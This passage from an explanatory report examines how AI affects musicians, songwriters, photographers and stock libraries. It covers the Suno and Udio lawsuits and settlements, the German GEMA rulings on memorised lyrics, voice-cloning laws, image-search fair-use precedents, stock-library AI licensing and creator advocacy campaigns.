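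When Spotify went public in 2018, each label that held shares decided how much of the proceeds to pass on to its artists. Warner sold its stake for $504 million and allotted $126 million to artists, but counted that money against whatever they owed the label. Sony paid its artists regardless of such debts. When Taylor Swift signed with Universal that November, she required the label to pay its artists cash from any sale of its Spotify shares, whatever they owed.

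Streaming royalties caused a longer argument. NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) explains that a streaming service pools its subscription income and divides a portion of it by all the plays on the platform. The label pays the artist a percentage of what it receives. In 2022 the British competition regulator estimated that 12 million streams a year might earn an artist about £12,000. It also found that the top 0.4 per cent of artists accounted for more than 60 per cent of streams. But it didn't find that labels or streaming services were making large excess profits, which suggests that better contracts alone would not give most musicians a living.

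Some musicians therefore want to be paid directly, without the money passing through a label. US law already requires this for part of the recording royalty from online radio, with 45 per cent going to the featured artist and 5 per cent to session players and backing singers. The proposed Living Wage for Musicians Act, which United Musicians and Allied Workers helped to write, would create a similar direct payment for streaming.

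### How a contract decides who gets paid

The following figures are invented. Suppose a streaming service has $70 million to pay for recordings in a month when subscribers play 10 billion streams. Each stream pays $0.007, so a song with a million streams earns its rightsholder $7,000. An artist on a 20 per cent royalty gets $1,400 of that.

Now suppose the same label licenses a million tracks to an AI company for $10 million and divides the money equally. Each track earns $10, of which the artist gets $2. A $10 million deal may therefore bring the people on the recordings almost nothing. Their contracts can raise that sum or reduce it to zero.

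| Invented case | From a million streams | From the AI licence, per track |
|---|---|---|
| Artist on a 20% royalty who owes the label nothing | $1,400 | $2 |
| Same artist, with $50,000 of an advance still to repay | $0 in cash | $0 in cash |
| Artist whose contract gives 50% of this kind of income | $3,500 | $5 |
| Artist whose label need not share money it can't tie to a track | $1,400 | $0 |
| Session player on a one-off fee, with no right to payment for new uses | $0 | $0 |

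An advance is money that a label pays up front and recovers from the artist's royalties. In the second row, the artist would need nearly 36 million streams to clear the debt. The label would have received $250,000 by then, because only the artist's 20 per cent share counts as repayment.

The third row depends on how the contract classifies the money. Many older contracts pay a low rate on sales and half the income from licences. In a dispute over Eminem's early recordings, an appeals court ruled in 2010 that iTunes downloads counted as licences, so the producers who had signed Eminem were due 50 per cent instead of 12 to 20 per cent. An artist whose contract has similar wording could argue that an AI deal is a licence too.

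The fourth row matters more for AI than it did for streaming. A service can count how often people play a song, but it is very hard to isolate one work's influence on a model, as discussed earlier under training, so someone has to choose whether to divide the fee equally, by popularity or in some other way. The label can also receive part of the price in forms not tied to any particular track, such as a lump sum for past infringement or shares in the AI company. In June 2025 Bloomberg reported that the majors were asking Suno and Udio for a small amount of equity along with licence fees.

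### The suits against Suno and Udio

Suno and Udio generate complete songs, including the singing, from a short text description. Udio opened to the public in April 2024. In June the three major record labels sued both companies through the RIAA, Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York, and accused them of "mass infringement". The suit against Udio came even sooner after launch than the one against Napster.

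Suno soon acknowledged in court that it had trained on nearly every decent-quality music file accessible online, NPR reports, but it argues that this was fair use. The labels' case has an advantage over the book cases that AI companies won. The labels say Suno's songs compete directly with the recordings it copied, whereas the judge in *Bartz* stressed that Claude's output did not resemble the authors' books. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI* makes this comparison and adds that rulings on books may not apply directly to music.

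The labels have also tried to increase the damages Suno could owe. American law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes, so Suno could owe at most $84 million for the 560 recordings in the first complaint against it. In May 2026 Universal and Sony asked to add 61,026 more, which they had found by running audio-matching software over Suno's training data. That would have raised the maximum above $9 billion. Suno's lawyers called the request a "too-familiar page from the standard playbook" of large rightsholders. The labels said they had not made it sooner because Suno had refused to hand over the data.

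Neither judge let the labels enlarge an existing case. Sony, which had asked to do so in New York over 30,442 recordings, filed a second suit against Udio in July. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that the two companies filed theirs in September, listing 60,202 recordings.

YouTube is again part of the dispute, because the labels accuse both AI companies of breaking its protections against downloading to get the songs. Suno has admitted using a program called YT-DLP to download audio from YouTube for training. Breaking a digital lock can be unlawful regardless of how the copy is used, so a court could rule that the training was fair use and still find against Suno on this claim. In April 2026 the judge in New York let Sony's version of the claim go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal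 Bid* (2026).

### Settlements and two kinds of licence

The majors began to settle about sixteen months after they sued. Universal settled with Udio on 29 October 2025 in a deal that included compensation and licences for a new service. Warner settled with Udio and then with Suno in November. Udio has since signed Merlin and the publisher Kobalt, and Suno has signed the music company BMG and the distributor Believe. Believe had blocked distribution of songs made with Suno only a few months earlier, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026).

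The licences differ mainly in what users may do with a finished song. Universal favours a "walled garden", and Udio has accepted one. Users can make and play AI songs on Udio's platform but cannot download them or release them elsewhere. Suno prefers what its chief music officer calls "open studios". It still allows downloads, but since September 2026 it has capped them at 20 a month for its cheaper subscription and 60 for the more expensive one. Udio's restriction prevents AI songs made there from taking a share of Spotify's payments. It also reflects the labels' experience after Napster, when they found that they could not recall a music file once listeners had it.

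In September 2026 Suno replaced its models with a new generation called v6. Its product chief, Jack Brody, says the company trained v6 from scratch on licensed recordings and on data about which songs users preferred, without any recordings from Universal or Sony. Campbell (2026), in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, reports that the two labels argue in their second suit that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music. The disagreement shows why labels want to inspect training data even after a developer has started buying licences.

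A decision on fair use is still some way off. Suno has asked the Massachusetts court to pause the second suit until it rules on fair use in the first, and motions that could decide the first case are due by 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Sony is the only major label without a Udio licence, and neither Sony nor Universal has one with Suno. Other owners continue to sue, including the Canadian collecting society SOCAN, owners of rights in Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music, and the music publisher Round Hill, which says it won't settle. In late summer Sony and Warner also sued Anthropic over what they say are tens of thousands of songs (Hong's report for Fortune names "Hallelujah" among them).

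Suno raised more than $400 million in 2026 at a valuation of $5.4 billion, which suggests that investors do not expect the lawsuits to destroy it. Napster never had that much money for licences or lawyers, so the labels can expect more from a settlement with Suno but face a stronger opponent in court.

### German lyrics inside ChatGPT

Songwriters had a separate victory in Germany. GEMA, the collecting society for German composers, lyricists and music publishers, had already fought YouTube for seven years over the price of a stream. Until the two settled in 2016, Germans who clicked on many music videos saw only a notice that the video was unavailable. GEMA was similarly firm on AI. In 2024 it proposed a licence under which developers would pay 30 per cent of their net income from generative AI, and that November it sued OpenAI, which had no licence.

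The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". ChatGPT reproduced much of the lyrics when users simply asked for them. OpenAI argued that its models don't store specific texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole, and that users were responsible for what they asked the chatbot to produce.

The Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025. It held that a model contains a copy of a song's lyrics if they are fixed in its weights and a user can get them out again. The form of the copy doesn't matter, even if the lyrics exist only as probabilities spread over billions of numbers. The court also found that the lyrics were too long and distinctive for the model's output to match them by coincidence.

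The court also accepted that the text and data mining exception can cover the copies a developer makes to assemble and analyse a training set. But the judges said that memorising a whole lyric goes beyond analysis and harms the songwriter's ability to sell it. They held OpenAI responsible for the outputs as well, because it had chosen the training data and the users' prompts were simple. GEMA lost only on a minor claim about garbled lyrics that ChatGPT had attributed to the songwriters. The judgment was open to appeal.

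This reasoning is narrower than a ban on unlicensed training, because a developer that could prove its model had memorised nothing might still rely on the exception. But it gives GEMA an interest in how models behave, because OpenAI can comply either by buying a licence or by stopping its models from repeating the songs.

GEMA won again in the same court on 31 July 2026, this time largely defeating Suno. According to the law firm CMS, Suno had argued that its model contained only mathematical patterns and that American fair use justified the training. *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that Suno disagrees with the ruling and is considering an appeal.

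### Musicians against their own labels

Artists' groups were suspicious of the label deals from the start. Irving Azoff, a manager who founded the Music Artists Coalition, said after Universal's agreement with Udio that everyone talks about partnership but "artists end up on the sidelines with scraps". He had made the same complaint in 2008, when labels were slow to share the money from their settlements with Napster and other file-sharing services.

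The coalition does not oppose AI licensing. Its director, Ron Gubitz, told NPR, "We're not anti-AI," and asked for consent, compensation and clarity, by which the group means openness about how companies authorise, manage and make money from AI uses of music. Songwriters have asked for much the same. In Britain, the Ivors Academy and other groups in the Council of Music Makers said in 2023 that labels and publishers should get each music-maker's explicit consent before licensing their work to AI companies.

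The labels reply that their licences are the best protection artists have. Universal said its agreement with Udio would provide "further revenue opportunities" for artists and songwriters. Warner's Kyncl called the Suno deal a "victory for the creative community" and said artists and songwriters could choose whether to let new AI songs use their names, voices and compositions. That choice covers imitation more clearly than training. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026), Warner decided which recordings to provide for v6, and each rightsholder decides how to distribute its share of Suno's revenue. The terms are secret, so an artist cannot easily check either decision.

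In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, which represents session players, sued Universal and Warner in New York. The union relies on a clause in its collective agreement that requires the labels to notify it and negotiate extra pay for the musicians when they put an existing recording to a "new use". The clause was written with uses such as film soundtracks in mind, and the union argues that training Suno and Udio also counts as a new use.

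Universal and Warner asked the judge in August to dismiss the case. They argue that the clause contains no rate for AI, so the union should raise the matter in contract talks. Universal had earlier said it would prefer to negotiate, and Warner said it was disappointed by the suit. The labels have a reasonable point about the missing rate, but the union also has a strong answer. It says the labels told the courts in 2024 that Suno and Udio were harming human creators, then signed licences without paying those creators for the new use.

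Houghton (2026) writes in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* that, if the suit survives, the union may be able to obtain the confidential licences and a list of every recording the labels handed over. Musicians are thus demanding disclosure from rightsholders as well as AI developers. A law that let only copyright owners inspect training data would often leave a session guitarist dependent on the label for information.

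### Laws against voice cloning

Labels and artists have cooperated much more easily on imitation. In April 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI versions of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, and listeners streamed it hundreds of thousands of times. Universal, which releases both singers' music, wanted it taken down but had a weak copyright claim, because American copyright in a recording covers the recorded sounds and allows others to imitate them. Its notice to YouTube relied on a short sample of another producer's work that happened to be in the track.

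Tennessee's legislature responded with the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, which passed unanimously and took effect in July 2024. An older state law, which grew out of disputes over Elvis Presley's image, already barred advertisers from using a person's name or likeness without permission. The new act adds the voice, including a simulation that listeners would readily identify with a particular person. It forbids publishing or performing such an imitation knowing that the person hasn't authorised it. It also forbids distributing a tool whose main purpose is to make unauthorised imitations. The act exempts news, criticism, satire and parody.

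The RIAA, the Recording Academy, the actors' and singers' union SAG-AFTRA and Nashville's songwriters supported the act, as did the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative-sector groups. Film studios worried about its effect on films about real people. The act also figured in the Senate's 2025 vote on whether to block state AI laws.

The federal NO FAKES Act would extend similar protection for voice and appearance to everyone in the country. Anyone who distributed an unauthorised replica would be liable, as would platforms that knowingly hosted one. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) puts platforms' maximum liability at $750,000 per work. The bill exempts some replicas to protect free speech. It would also preempt future state laws on digital replicas, but its sponsors say existing laws such as Tennessee's would survive.

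The bill has unusually broad support. By May 2025, record labels, streaming platforms, AI companies and artists had all endorsed it (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *AI Could Endanger the Music Industry. Here's How Congress Can Protect Artists*, 2025). More than 16,000 people signed SAG-AFTRA's letter in its favour (Fuster, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*, 2026). In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously and sent it to the full Senate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes it because platforms afraid of liability may filter out lawful parody and commentary.

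Labels and artists could unite against voice cloning partly because there was no money to divide. A streaming pool is a fixed sum, so a larger share for the artist means a smaller one for the label. Neither Drake nor Universal earns money from a cloned Drake song, and it may draw listeners away from both. They also need each other to stop cloning, because the singer has the right to the voice and the label has the lawyers and the staff who search for copies. The ELVIS Act lets a label with an exclusive contract sue on the artist's behalf.

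The bill offers limited help to fraud victims, although Blackburn also presents it as protection from "scammers and online predators". The right belongs to the person imitated, so parents who lose money to a fake version of their child's voice would have no claim of their own.

Labels and artists may find it harder to agree once authorised voice clones earn money. SAG-AFTRA prepared for this in its 2024 contract with the major labels, which requires a singer's consent and a minimum payment before a label releases a recording with a digital replica of that singer's voice. Singers with less bargaining power may still feel pressure to consent when they sign. Session players have less to gain from these laws because few listeners could identify a bass player from a recording. The lawsuit over the "new use" clause matters more to them.

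## What did photographers and stock libraries learn from image search?

American courts let search engines copy whole photographs without permission as long as they showed users a small version, and AI developers now rely on those rulings. When Google began to show pictures at full size, picture agencies turned to European competition law, and the largest of them, Getty Images, obtained a licence. Meanwhile, cheap subscriptions cut what photographers earned from each sale. Libraries could make up for low prices with volume, but individual photographers usually couldn't, so libraries and photographers wanted different things by the time AI companies became customers.

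### Thumbnails in court

In January 1999 a search engine called Arriba Soft crawled websites that carried Leslie Kelly's photographs of the American West. Its crawler downloaded 35 of the photographs at full size, made a small, low-resolution copy, or thumbnail, of each, and then deleted the full-size files. When Kelly objected, Arriba removed the thumbnails that came from his own sites and stopped crawling those sites. It removed others, taken from third parties' sites, only after he sued.

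In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corporation* (2003), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, weighed the four fair use factors. The purpose of the copying favoured Arriba because Kelly's pictures were art, while the thumbnails helped people find things. The judges contrasted this with copying a CD to an MP3 file, which people play for the same enjoyment as the disc. The nature of the work favoured Kelly because his photographs were creative, but only slightly because he had already published them. The amount copied favoured neither side because Arriba needed to copy whole pictures for users to recognise them. The effect on the market favoured Arriba because thumbnails blur when enlarged. Anyone who wanted a good copy still had to visit Kelly's site, and the thumbnails helped people get there.

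Arriba had also shown the full-size pictures through in-line linking, in which the user's browser fetched the picture from the original site but displayed it inside Arriba's page. The same court had ruled in 2002 that this infringed Kelly's rights, as the Congressional Research Service's *“Fair Use” on the Internet* explains. The court withdrew that opinion the next year because neither side had properly raised the issue, so photographers lost the ruling that would have helped them most in their later dispute with Google.

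Perfect 10, which sold subscriptions to pictures of nude models, raised the question again. Other websites republished its pictures without permission, and Google's image search found those copies. Perfect 10 began sending Google notices in May 2001 and sued in November 2004.

In *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2007), the Ninth Circuit adopted a "server test", under which a company displays a picture only if its own computers store it and send it out. Google stored the thumbnails, so it needed a defence for those. It was not liable for displaying the full-size pictures, because it did not store them and only gave the user's browser an address from which to fetch them. Perfect 10 objected that Google's frame around the picture made it look like part of Google's own page. The judges answered that copyright law, unlike trademark law, does not protect owners against that kind of confusion.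 Google could still be liable for helping users reach infringing copies.

The court then decided that the thumbnails were probably fair use, for much the same reasons as in Kelly's case. Davis Wright Tremaine's *9th Circuit Finds Google Not Liable for Copyright* (2007), a law firm's summary, highlights the court's view that image search served a different purpose from the originals and greatly benefited the public. Perfect 10 had an argument that Kelly lacked, because it licensed small versions of its pictures for mobile phones. But it had no evidence that people were downloading Google's thumbnails to their phones instead, and the judges called that harm hypothetical. They did help copyright owners on one point, by holding that even early in a case, the company that copied must show that its fair use defence is likely to succeed.

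In October 2015, the federal appeals court in New York applied similar reasoning to books. Google had scanned tens of millions of library books without asking the authors. Judge Pierre Leval held that the scanning, the search function and the display of short snippets were all fair use, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc*. Readers could learn whether a book mentioned a subject, but the snippets could not replace the book.

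### Do the search rulings cover AI training?

AI developers can base a defence on these three cases. Like Arriba and Google, they copy whole works, but they argue that the copying serves a new purpose and that the public never sees the copies. The judge in *Bartz* accepted the core of that argument.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Arriba soon deleted its full-size copies, while Anthropic kept its pirated books. Ross was building a rival to Westlaw, but Arriba's thumbnails did not compete with Kelly's photographs. In its 2025 report on AI training, the Copyright Office also thought that copying entire works was less clearly justified for AI than for thumbnails or Google Books.

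For photographers, image generators differ from image search mainly in their effect on the market. A generator can produce a full-size picture that an advertiser can use immediately, without sending the advertiser to anybody's website. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked picture buyers about their use of AI while reviewing a merger between Getty and its rival Shutterstock. A material proportion of them already used some pictures that AI had made or altered, and a quarter of those it surveyed expected to use AI considerably more within two years, according to the CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2026). This is good evidence that AI pictures compete with stock photographs, but it doesn't show that copying any particular photograph caused a loss. It would therefore help photographers most in a court that accepts the idea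 of market dilution.

### Full-size pictures and a complaint in Brussels

In January 2013 Google redesigned its image search to show large, high-resolution pictures that users could download without visiting the source site. The server test made this hard to challenge in the United States. An American trade body for picture libraries joined a European complaint instead, saying it had "no viable option" at home because of the Ninth Circuit's rulings and weaker US antitrust law. The Digital Media Licensing Association's *CEPIC submits EU antitrust complaint against Google Images* gives this explanation and the complaint's main points.

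CEPIC, which represents European picture agencies, filed a complaint with the European Commission on 8 November 2013. It accused Google, which handled up to 95 per cent of European searches, of abusing its dominance to keep users on its own pages. Owners could keep their pictures out of Google's new image display only by leaving all its services, including ordinary web search. CEPIC asked for a machine-readable way to state how Google could use each picture. It also reported that 85 per cent of pictures found through visual search were unlawful copies, but that figure came from its own members.

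The complaint brought together groups that often bargain against one another. CEPIC lists 20 supporting organisations, including picture libraries, news agencies, Professional Photographers of America and the Graphic Artists Guild, which represents illustrators. A library and a photographer may disagree about how to divide the fee for a picture, but both lose it when a customer downloads the picture from Google for free.

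Getty supported CEPIC's complaint and filed its own in April 2016. Its general counsel said traffic to its site had fallen by 85 per cent immediately after the redesign, according to Fine's *Getty Images and Google Drama Ends in Partnership*. Getty had spent two years trying to negotiate. Google told it to accept the new format or withdraw from image search, according to Information Today's *EU: Getty Images files complaint against Google*.

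The copyright scholar Matthew Sag thought Getty probably wanted an arrangement like the one the review site Yelp got in 2013. After an American investigation, Google agreed to let such sites keep their material out of Google's own displays without disappearing from search. But Sag, in *Getty Images has filed a competition law complaint against Google*, considered Getty's case weaker than Yelp's because Getty did not compete with Google in the same way.

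In November 2016, three years after going to the Commission, CEPIC (2016) was still petitioning the competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, to deal with its complaint. Getty reached its own agreement with Google before the Commission acted. On 9 February 2018, Getty Images (2018) announced a multi-year global licence that let Google use its pictures in various products. The companies did not disclose the price.

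Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Make Changes To Image Search For Getty Images & Others* (2018) reports that Getty told its contributors it was dropping the complaint because Google would make copyright notices more prominent and remove the "View Image" button. The button had let users open a picture without the page around it. Google removed it on 15 February, but users could still open a picture separately by right-clicking it.

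The button's removal could benefit every photographer, not just Getty and its contributors, who alone could benefit from the licence. Google later met part of CEPIC's request too, by starting to show photographers' credits in 2018 and adding a "Licensable" badge to some search results in 2020.

These disputes help explain why photographers distrust opt-outs. Arriba stopped crawling Kelly's own sites when he complained, but other sites still had his pictures. CEPIC's members could opt out of Google Images only by giving up the search traffic they depended on. An AI crawler can cause the first problem if it collects pictures from third parties, and the second if it also serves a search engine.

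### From hundreds of dollars to ten cents

The second shock came from inside the trade. Stock photography had been a business of fairly few pictures at high prices until "microstock" sites such as iStockphoto and Shutterstock began accepting work from anyone with a decent camera. Customers could buy a picture for about a dollar or subscribe and download many.

Jeff Howe's 2006 *Wired* article "The Rise of Crowdsourcing" describes how cheap online stock photos affected one freelance photographer, Mark Harmel. Harmel offered pictures to a museum at a discounted $100 to $150 each, but the museum found what it needed on iStockphoto for about a dollar a picture. In 2000, Harmel had made roughly $69,000 from 100 stock photographs. In 2005, he made $59,000 from more than 1,000, so the average picture earned less than a tenth of what it had five years earlier. Getty responded to the competition by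 buying iStockphoto in 2006.

Pay fell again for contributors who had started with microstock. On 1 June 2020 Shutterstock replaced its fixed payments with a share of each sale, from 15 to 40 per cent depending on how much a contributor had sold that year. Every contributor returns to the lowest level each January. A photographer in Portugal told the CMA that the minimum payment had dropped from $0.38 a download to $0.10. Many contributors cite a 74 per cent cut, but that figure measures the fall to the minimum, not the average change in their pay.

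The CMA's *Contributor responses to the Interim Report* (2026) contains other figures from people who make a living this way. Emmanuel Lavigne, a Canadian contributor, had about 16,800 works on sale across ten platforms and had earned about CAD 83,000 from them since 2018, or less than CAD 5 per work over roughly eight years. Contributors reported these figures themselves, and several of the letters share wording, so the letters are better evidence of what organised contributors want than of average earnings.

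Stock libraries and the photographers who contribute to them have different interests, partly because they make money differently. Shutterstock earns something on every sale, whoever took the picture. More uploads make its subscription more attractive, but they also give each photographer more competition. Photographers can offer the same work to several libraries, but they have little influence over the terms at any of them.

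Contracts also limit what contributors can do about misuse. Several letters quote a Shutterstock term that forbids contributors from suing the company's customers without its written permission. A photographer would therefore need Shutterstock's permission to sue an AI developer that bought pictures from the company and then broke the licence.

### Getty sues and Shutterstock sells

The two largest libraries reacted differently to image generators. Getty banned AI-generated pictures from its collection in September 2022, citing legal risks. A month later, Shutterstock announced that it would offer its customers OpenAI's image generator and set up a fund to pay contributors whose work had helped to train it.

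Shutterstock has since built a large business supplying training data. It signed a six-year agreement with OpenAI in 2023 and has also made deals with Nvidia, Meta and Amazon, according to *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026). Bloomberg reported that AI licensing brought in $104 million in 2023. The microstock market suits this trade well because AI developers need millions of varied pictures with descriptions, and Shutterstock already has permission to license them.

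Contributors receive much less of the money. Victoria Sergeeva, who has almost 17,000 works on Shutterstock, received a single payment of $5.35 from its contributor fund in October 2025, or about three hundredths of a cent per work. A month earlier she had received $286.70 from Adobe, which runs a rival library and pays contributors an annual bonus for training its generator, Firefly. The two sums aren't strictly comparable, since her collections and sales may differ between the libraries, but they show that paying contributors more is possible. Shutterstock didn't give her a calculation method she could use to check its payment.

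In January 2023 Getty sued Stability AI in London, alleging that the company had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty pictures. At the trial in June 2025 Getty dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the finished model was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

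The High Court rejected that argument in November 2025, finding that the model did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, over some AI images with imitations of its watermarks. Such false watermarks also give agencies a reason to support labels that record where a picture came from.

A week after that ruling, the Munich court reached a different result for song lyrics, but GEMA had shown that ChatGPT could repeat the lyrics on request. Although Getty's case and Perfect 10's raised separate questions under different laws, photographers lost both because the judges could not find a copy where the law required one. Under the American server test, Google had no full-size copy because another website stored it. The London judge found no copy in Stable Diffusion because training had changed the model's weights without storing the pictures in them.

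In 2026 Getty took its copyright claim to the Court of Appeal, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports. In a separate American suit, Getty accuses Stability of copying more than 12 million photographs. A judge in California let most of that suit go ahead in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). Smaller owners have also sued, including Evox, which photographs cars. Its complaint against Stability and two other companies covers at least 100,000 pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

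Getty is willing to use AI and to sell to AI companies. In 2023 it launched its own image generator, built with Nvidia's technology and trained only on pictures it had the right to use, which it markets as "commercially safe". It licensed pictures to the AI search company Perplexity in October 2025 and to OpenAI in June 2026. Under the OpenAI agreement, ChatGPT can show Getty's pictures in its answers, but OpenAI cannot train on them. Anyone who wants to reproduce a picture still has to buy a licence from Getty. The agreement resembles Getty's 2018 deal with Google, except that training is now also in dispute.

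The two libraries had meanwhile agreed in January 2025 to merge. The American authorities cleared the deal without conditions in February 2026, as Shutterstock (2026) announced. The CMA cleared it in May on condition that Shutterstock sell its editorial business, which supplies pictures of news, sport and celebrities. Getty then gave notice to end the agreement, according to the CMA's *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans* (2026), published on 7 July.

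The CMA had no such concern about ordinary stock pictures, where it expected Adobe, Canva and AI companies to compete strongly with the merged library. It also found that customers had been slow to take up Getty's and Shutterstock's own AI tools. That gives both libraries a reason to keep earning money from other companies' AI products.

Contributors had asked the CMA to consider how few large buyers photographers would have left after the merger, and to require consent and fair payment for AI training. The merger did not go ahead, so they still have two large libraries to sell through, but they got none of the protections they wanted.

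### Consent, and who should disclose what

Associations of photographers and illustrators mostly want an opt-in rule, under which developers need a creator's consent before training on a picture. In surveys by DACS, a British collecting society for visual artists, 96 per cent of artists said they had not given permission for training, and nearly two-thirds did not know whether anyone had used their work. These artists have little money for finding out, since their median income in 2024 was £12,500. Illustrators also co-sponsored AB 412, a California bill on training-data disclosure.

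Creators can insist on opt-in and still accept some deals. Gould argues that DACS could negotiate blanket licences for AI training and pass the fees on to its members. Contributors to stock libraries want a choice for each picture or for their whole collection, and some also want to withdraw consent later. Withdrawal would be hard to enforce once a developer has trained a model on the pictures.

Stock libraries have less reason to favor opt-in. They sell AI developers very large, ready-to-use collections, which would shrink if every contributor had to agree first. Shutterstock instead lets contributors opt out of future data sales. Several of those who wrote to the CMA did not consider this a meaningful choice, and opting out does not affect pictures that a customer has already used.

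Disclosure rules could help or hurt a library, depending on who has to disclose. In August 2023, Getty joined news publishers and the National Press Photographers Association in an open letter calling for transparency about training data. In its London case against Stability, Getty lacked evidence about where the training had taken place, and better records could help it in other cases. If developers had to name their sources, they would also have more reason to buy pictures from a library instead of collecting them from the web. That should help Shutterstock even more, because it sells so much training data.

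Libraries would be less keen on a rule requiring them to publish their own AI contracts. Contributors asked the CMA for such a rule, covering the terms of each deal and the revenue it generated. With those figures, Sergeeva could work out whether $5.35 was a fair share, and other AI companies could see what Shutterstock's customers had paid and demand the same price. Getty has not published the terms of its agreement with OpenAI either. The libraries have good commercial reasons to support disclosure by developers and resist it for themselves, much like the record labels in their dispute with session musicians.

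Many photographers keep the copyright in the pictures they give to a library, which puts them in a better position than session musicians in one respect. A law that let copyright owners inspect training records would give these photographers direct access. They might still struggle to find their work among millions of files, and Shutterstock's contract could stop them from suing its customers over what they found.

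Some contributors also complain that they cannot audit the libraries' royalty accounts or records of how customers use their pictures. Those audits would not help anyone learn what an image generator can do, but open training data has helped with that at least once. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 known images of child sexual abuse through LAION-5B, a public list of links to pictures that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. A model trained on such material may be better at producing more of it. The researchers could check the pictures without owning them because anyone could download the list.

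## What holds the joint campaigns together, and what divides them?

Publishers, musicians and photographers mostly fought the platforms separately, but they have campaigned together on AI since 2023. They agree that governments should not let AI developers copy works without permission, though they agree much less about who should give that permission and who should be paid.

### Three campaigns with many of the same members

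The Human Artistry Campaign began on 16 March 2023 at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, with seven principles. The RIAA, the record labels' association, announced it in *Human Artistry Campaign Launches, Announces AI Principles* (2023), which names no funder. Music Business Worldwide's *Human Artistry Campaign* credits the RIAA and the National Music Publishers' Association with forming it. About two-thirds of the 45 members listed at the launch came from music. Others included the News/Media Alliance, two photographers' associations, and the unions of American baseball, football and hockey players, since AI can also imitate athletes. The campaign had more than 70 members by that June, according to PRS for Music's *How the Human Artistry Campaign is defending human creativity* (2023). By May 2025 it had more than 180, in 34 countries, according to the campaign's *Opposition to Federal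 Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025).

The British Creative Rights in AI Coalition started on 16 December 2024, shortly before the government opened a consultation on copyright and AI. A year later it had more than 70 members, including some AI businesses. AOP's *Creative Rights In AI Coalition Calls On Government To Protect Copyright* (2024), from an association of online publishers, reports the launch without naming a funder. It also reports a YouGov poll of 2,149 British adults, released the same day with the campaign group Reset Tech. In the poll, 72 per cent wanted AI companies to pay royalties for training material, and 80 per cent wanted them to make public everything their models had trained on. The poll deserves some caution because it was released to launch a campaign, but the public disclosure that 80 per cent supported goes further than the coalition's own principles.

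The Digital Creators Coalition is the oldest of the three and works mainly on trade policy and foreign copyright laws. It seems to have grown out of a monthly meeting of copyright advocates that the RIAA started. CreativeFuture's *Filings*, a record kept by an American copyright advocacy group, shows the meetings had begun by January 2019. At least 40 organisations signed the coalition's September 2025 letter to the head of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office. Half of them had been on the Human Artistry Campaign's launch list, including the RIAA, the News/Media Alliance and the musicians' and actors' unions.

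### What the principles ask for

The table sorts the campaigns' principles into the five kinds of demand introduced earlier. A principle counts twice if it includes two kinds of demand. The Digital Creators Coalition has no comparable list, so its column counts the main positions on AI in two letters, Digital Creators Coalition (2025) and Digital Creators Coalition (2026).

| Kind of demand | Human Artistry Campaign (7 principles) | Creative Rights in AI Coalition (3 principles) | Digital Creators Coalition (2 positions) |
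|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Permission and payment | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2. Training-data disclosure | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Usage reporting | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Labels; voice and likeness | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Frontier safety measures | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None of these | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the four principles in the bottom row, the Human Artistry Campaign welcomes technology as a tool, praises human art, reserves copyright for human work and asks for a say in policymaking. Its other three principles contain all its demands on AI developers. The British coalition's third principle, on economic growth, is counted under permission and payment because it is an argument for licensing.

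None of the campaigns asks for a frontier safety measure. The Human Artistry Campaign comes closest in its sixth principle, which calls for complete records of the copyrighted works used in training and for "algorithmic transparency". But the principle doesn't define that phrase or say who should be able to read the records, and a safety tester would need to know both.

Britain's Creative Rights in AI Coalition later cited safety directly, as a supporting argument for transparency, which it already wanted for copyright reasons. In *written evidence (AIC0001)* sent to a House of Lords committee in December 2025, it noted that transparency also matters for safety testing, finding bias and keeping illegal material out of training data. It wanted the government to rule out a new copyright exception first and then consider transparency in this wider sense, perhaps as part of a future AI bill.

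### The fight over the 2019 directive

The closest precedent for these campaigns is the fight over the EU Copyright Directive, which gave press publishers a right over online uses of their articles and made upload sites liable for the music their users upload. Music, film and press companies supported it, while Google, Facebook and civil society groups such as European Digital Rights and the consumer association BEUC opposed it.

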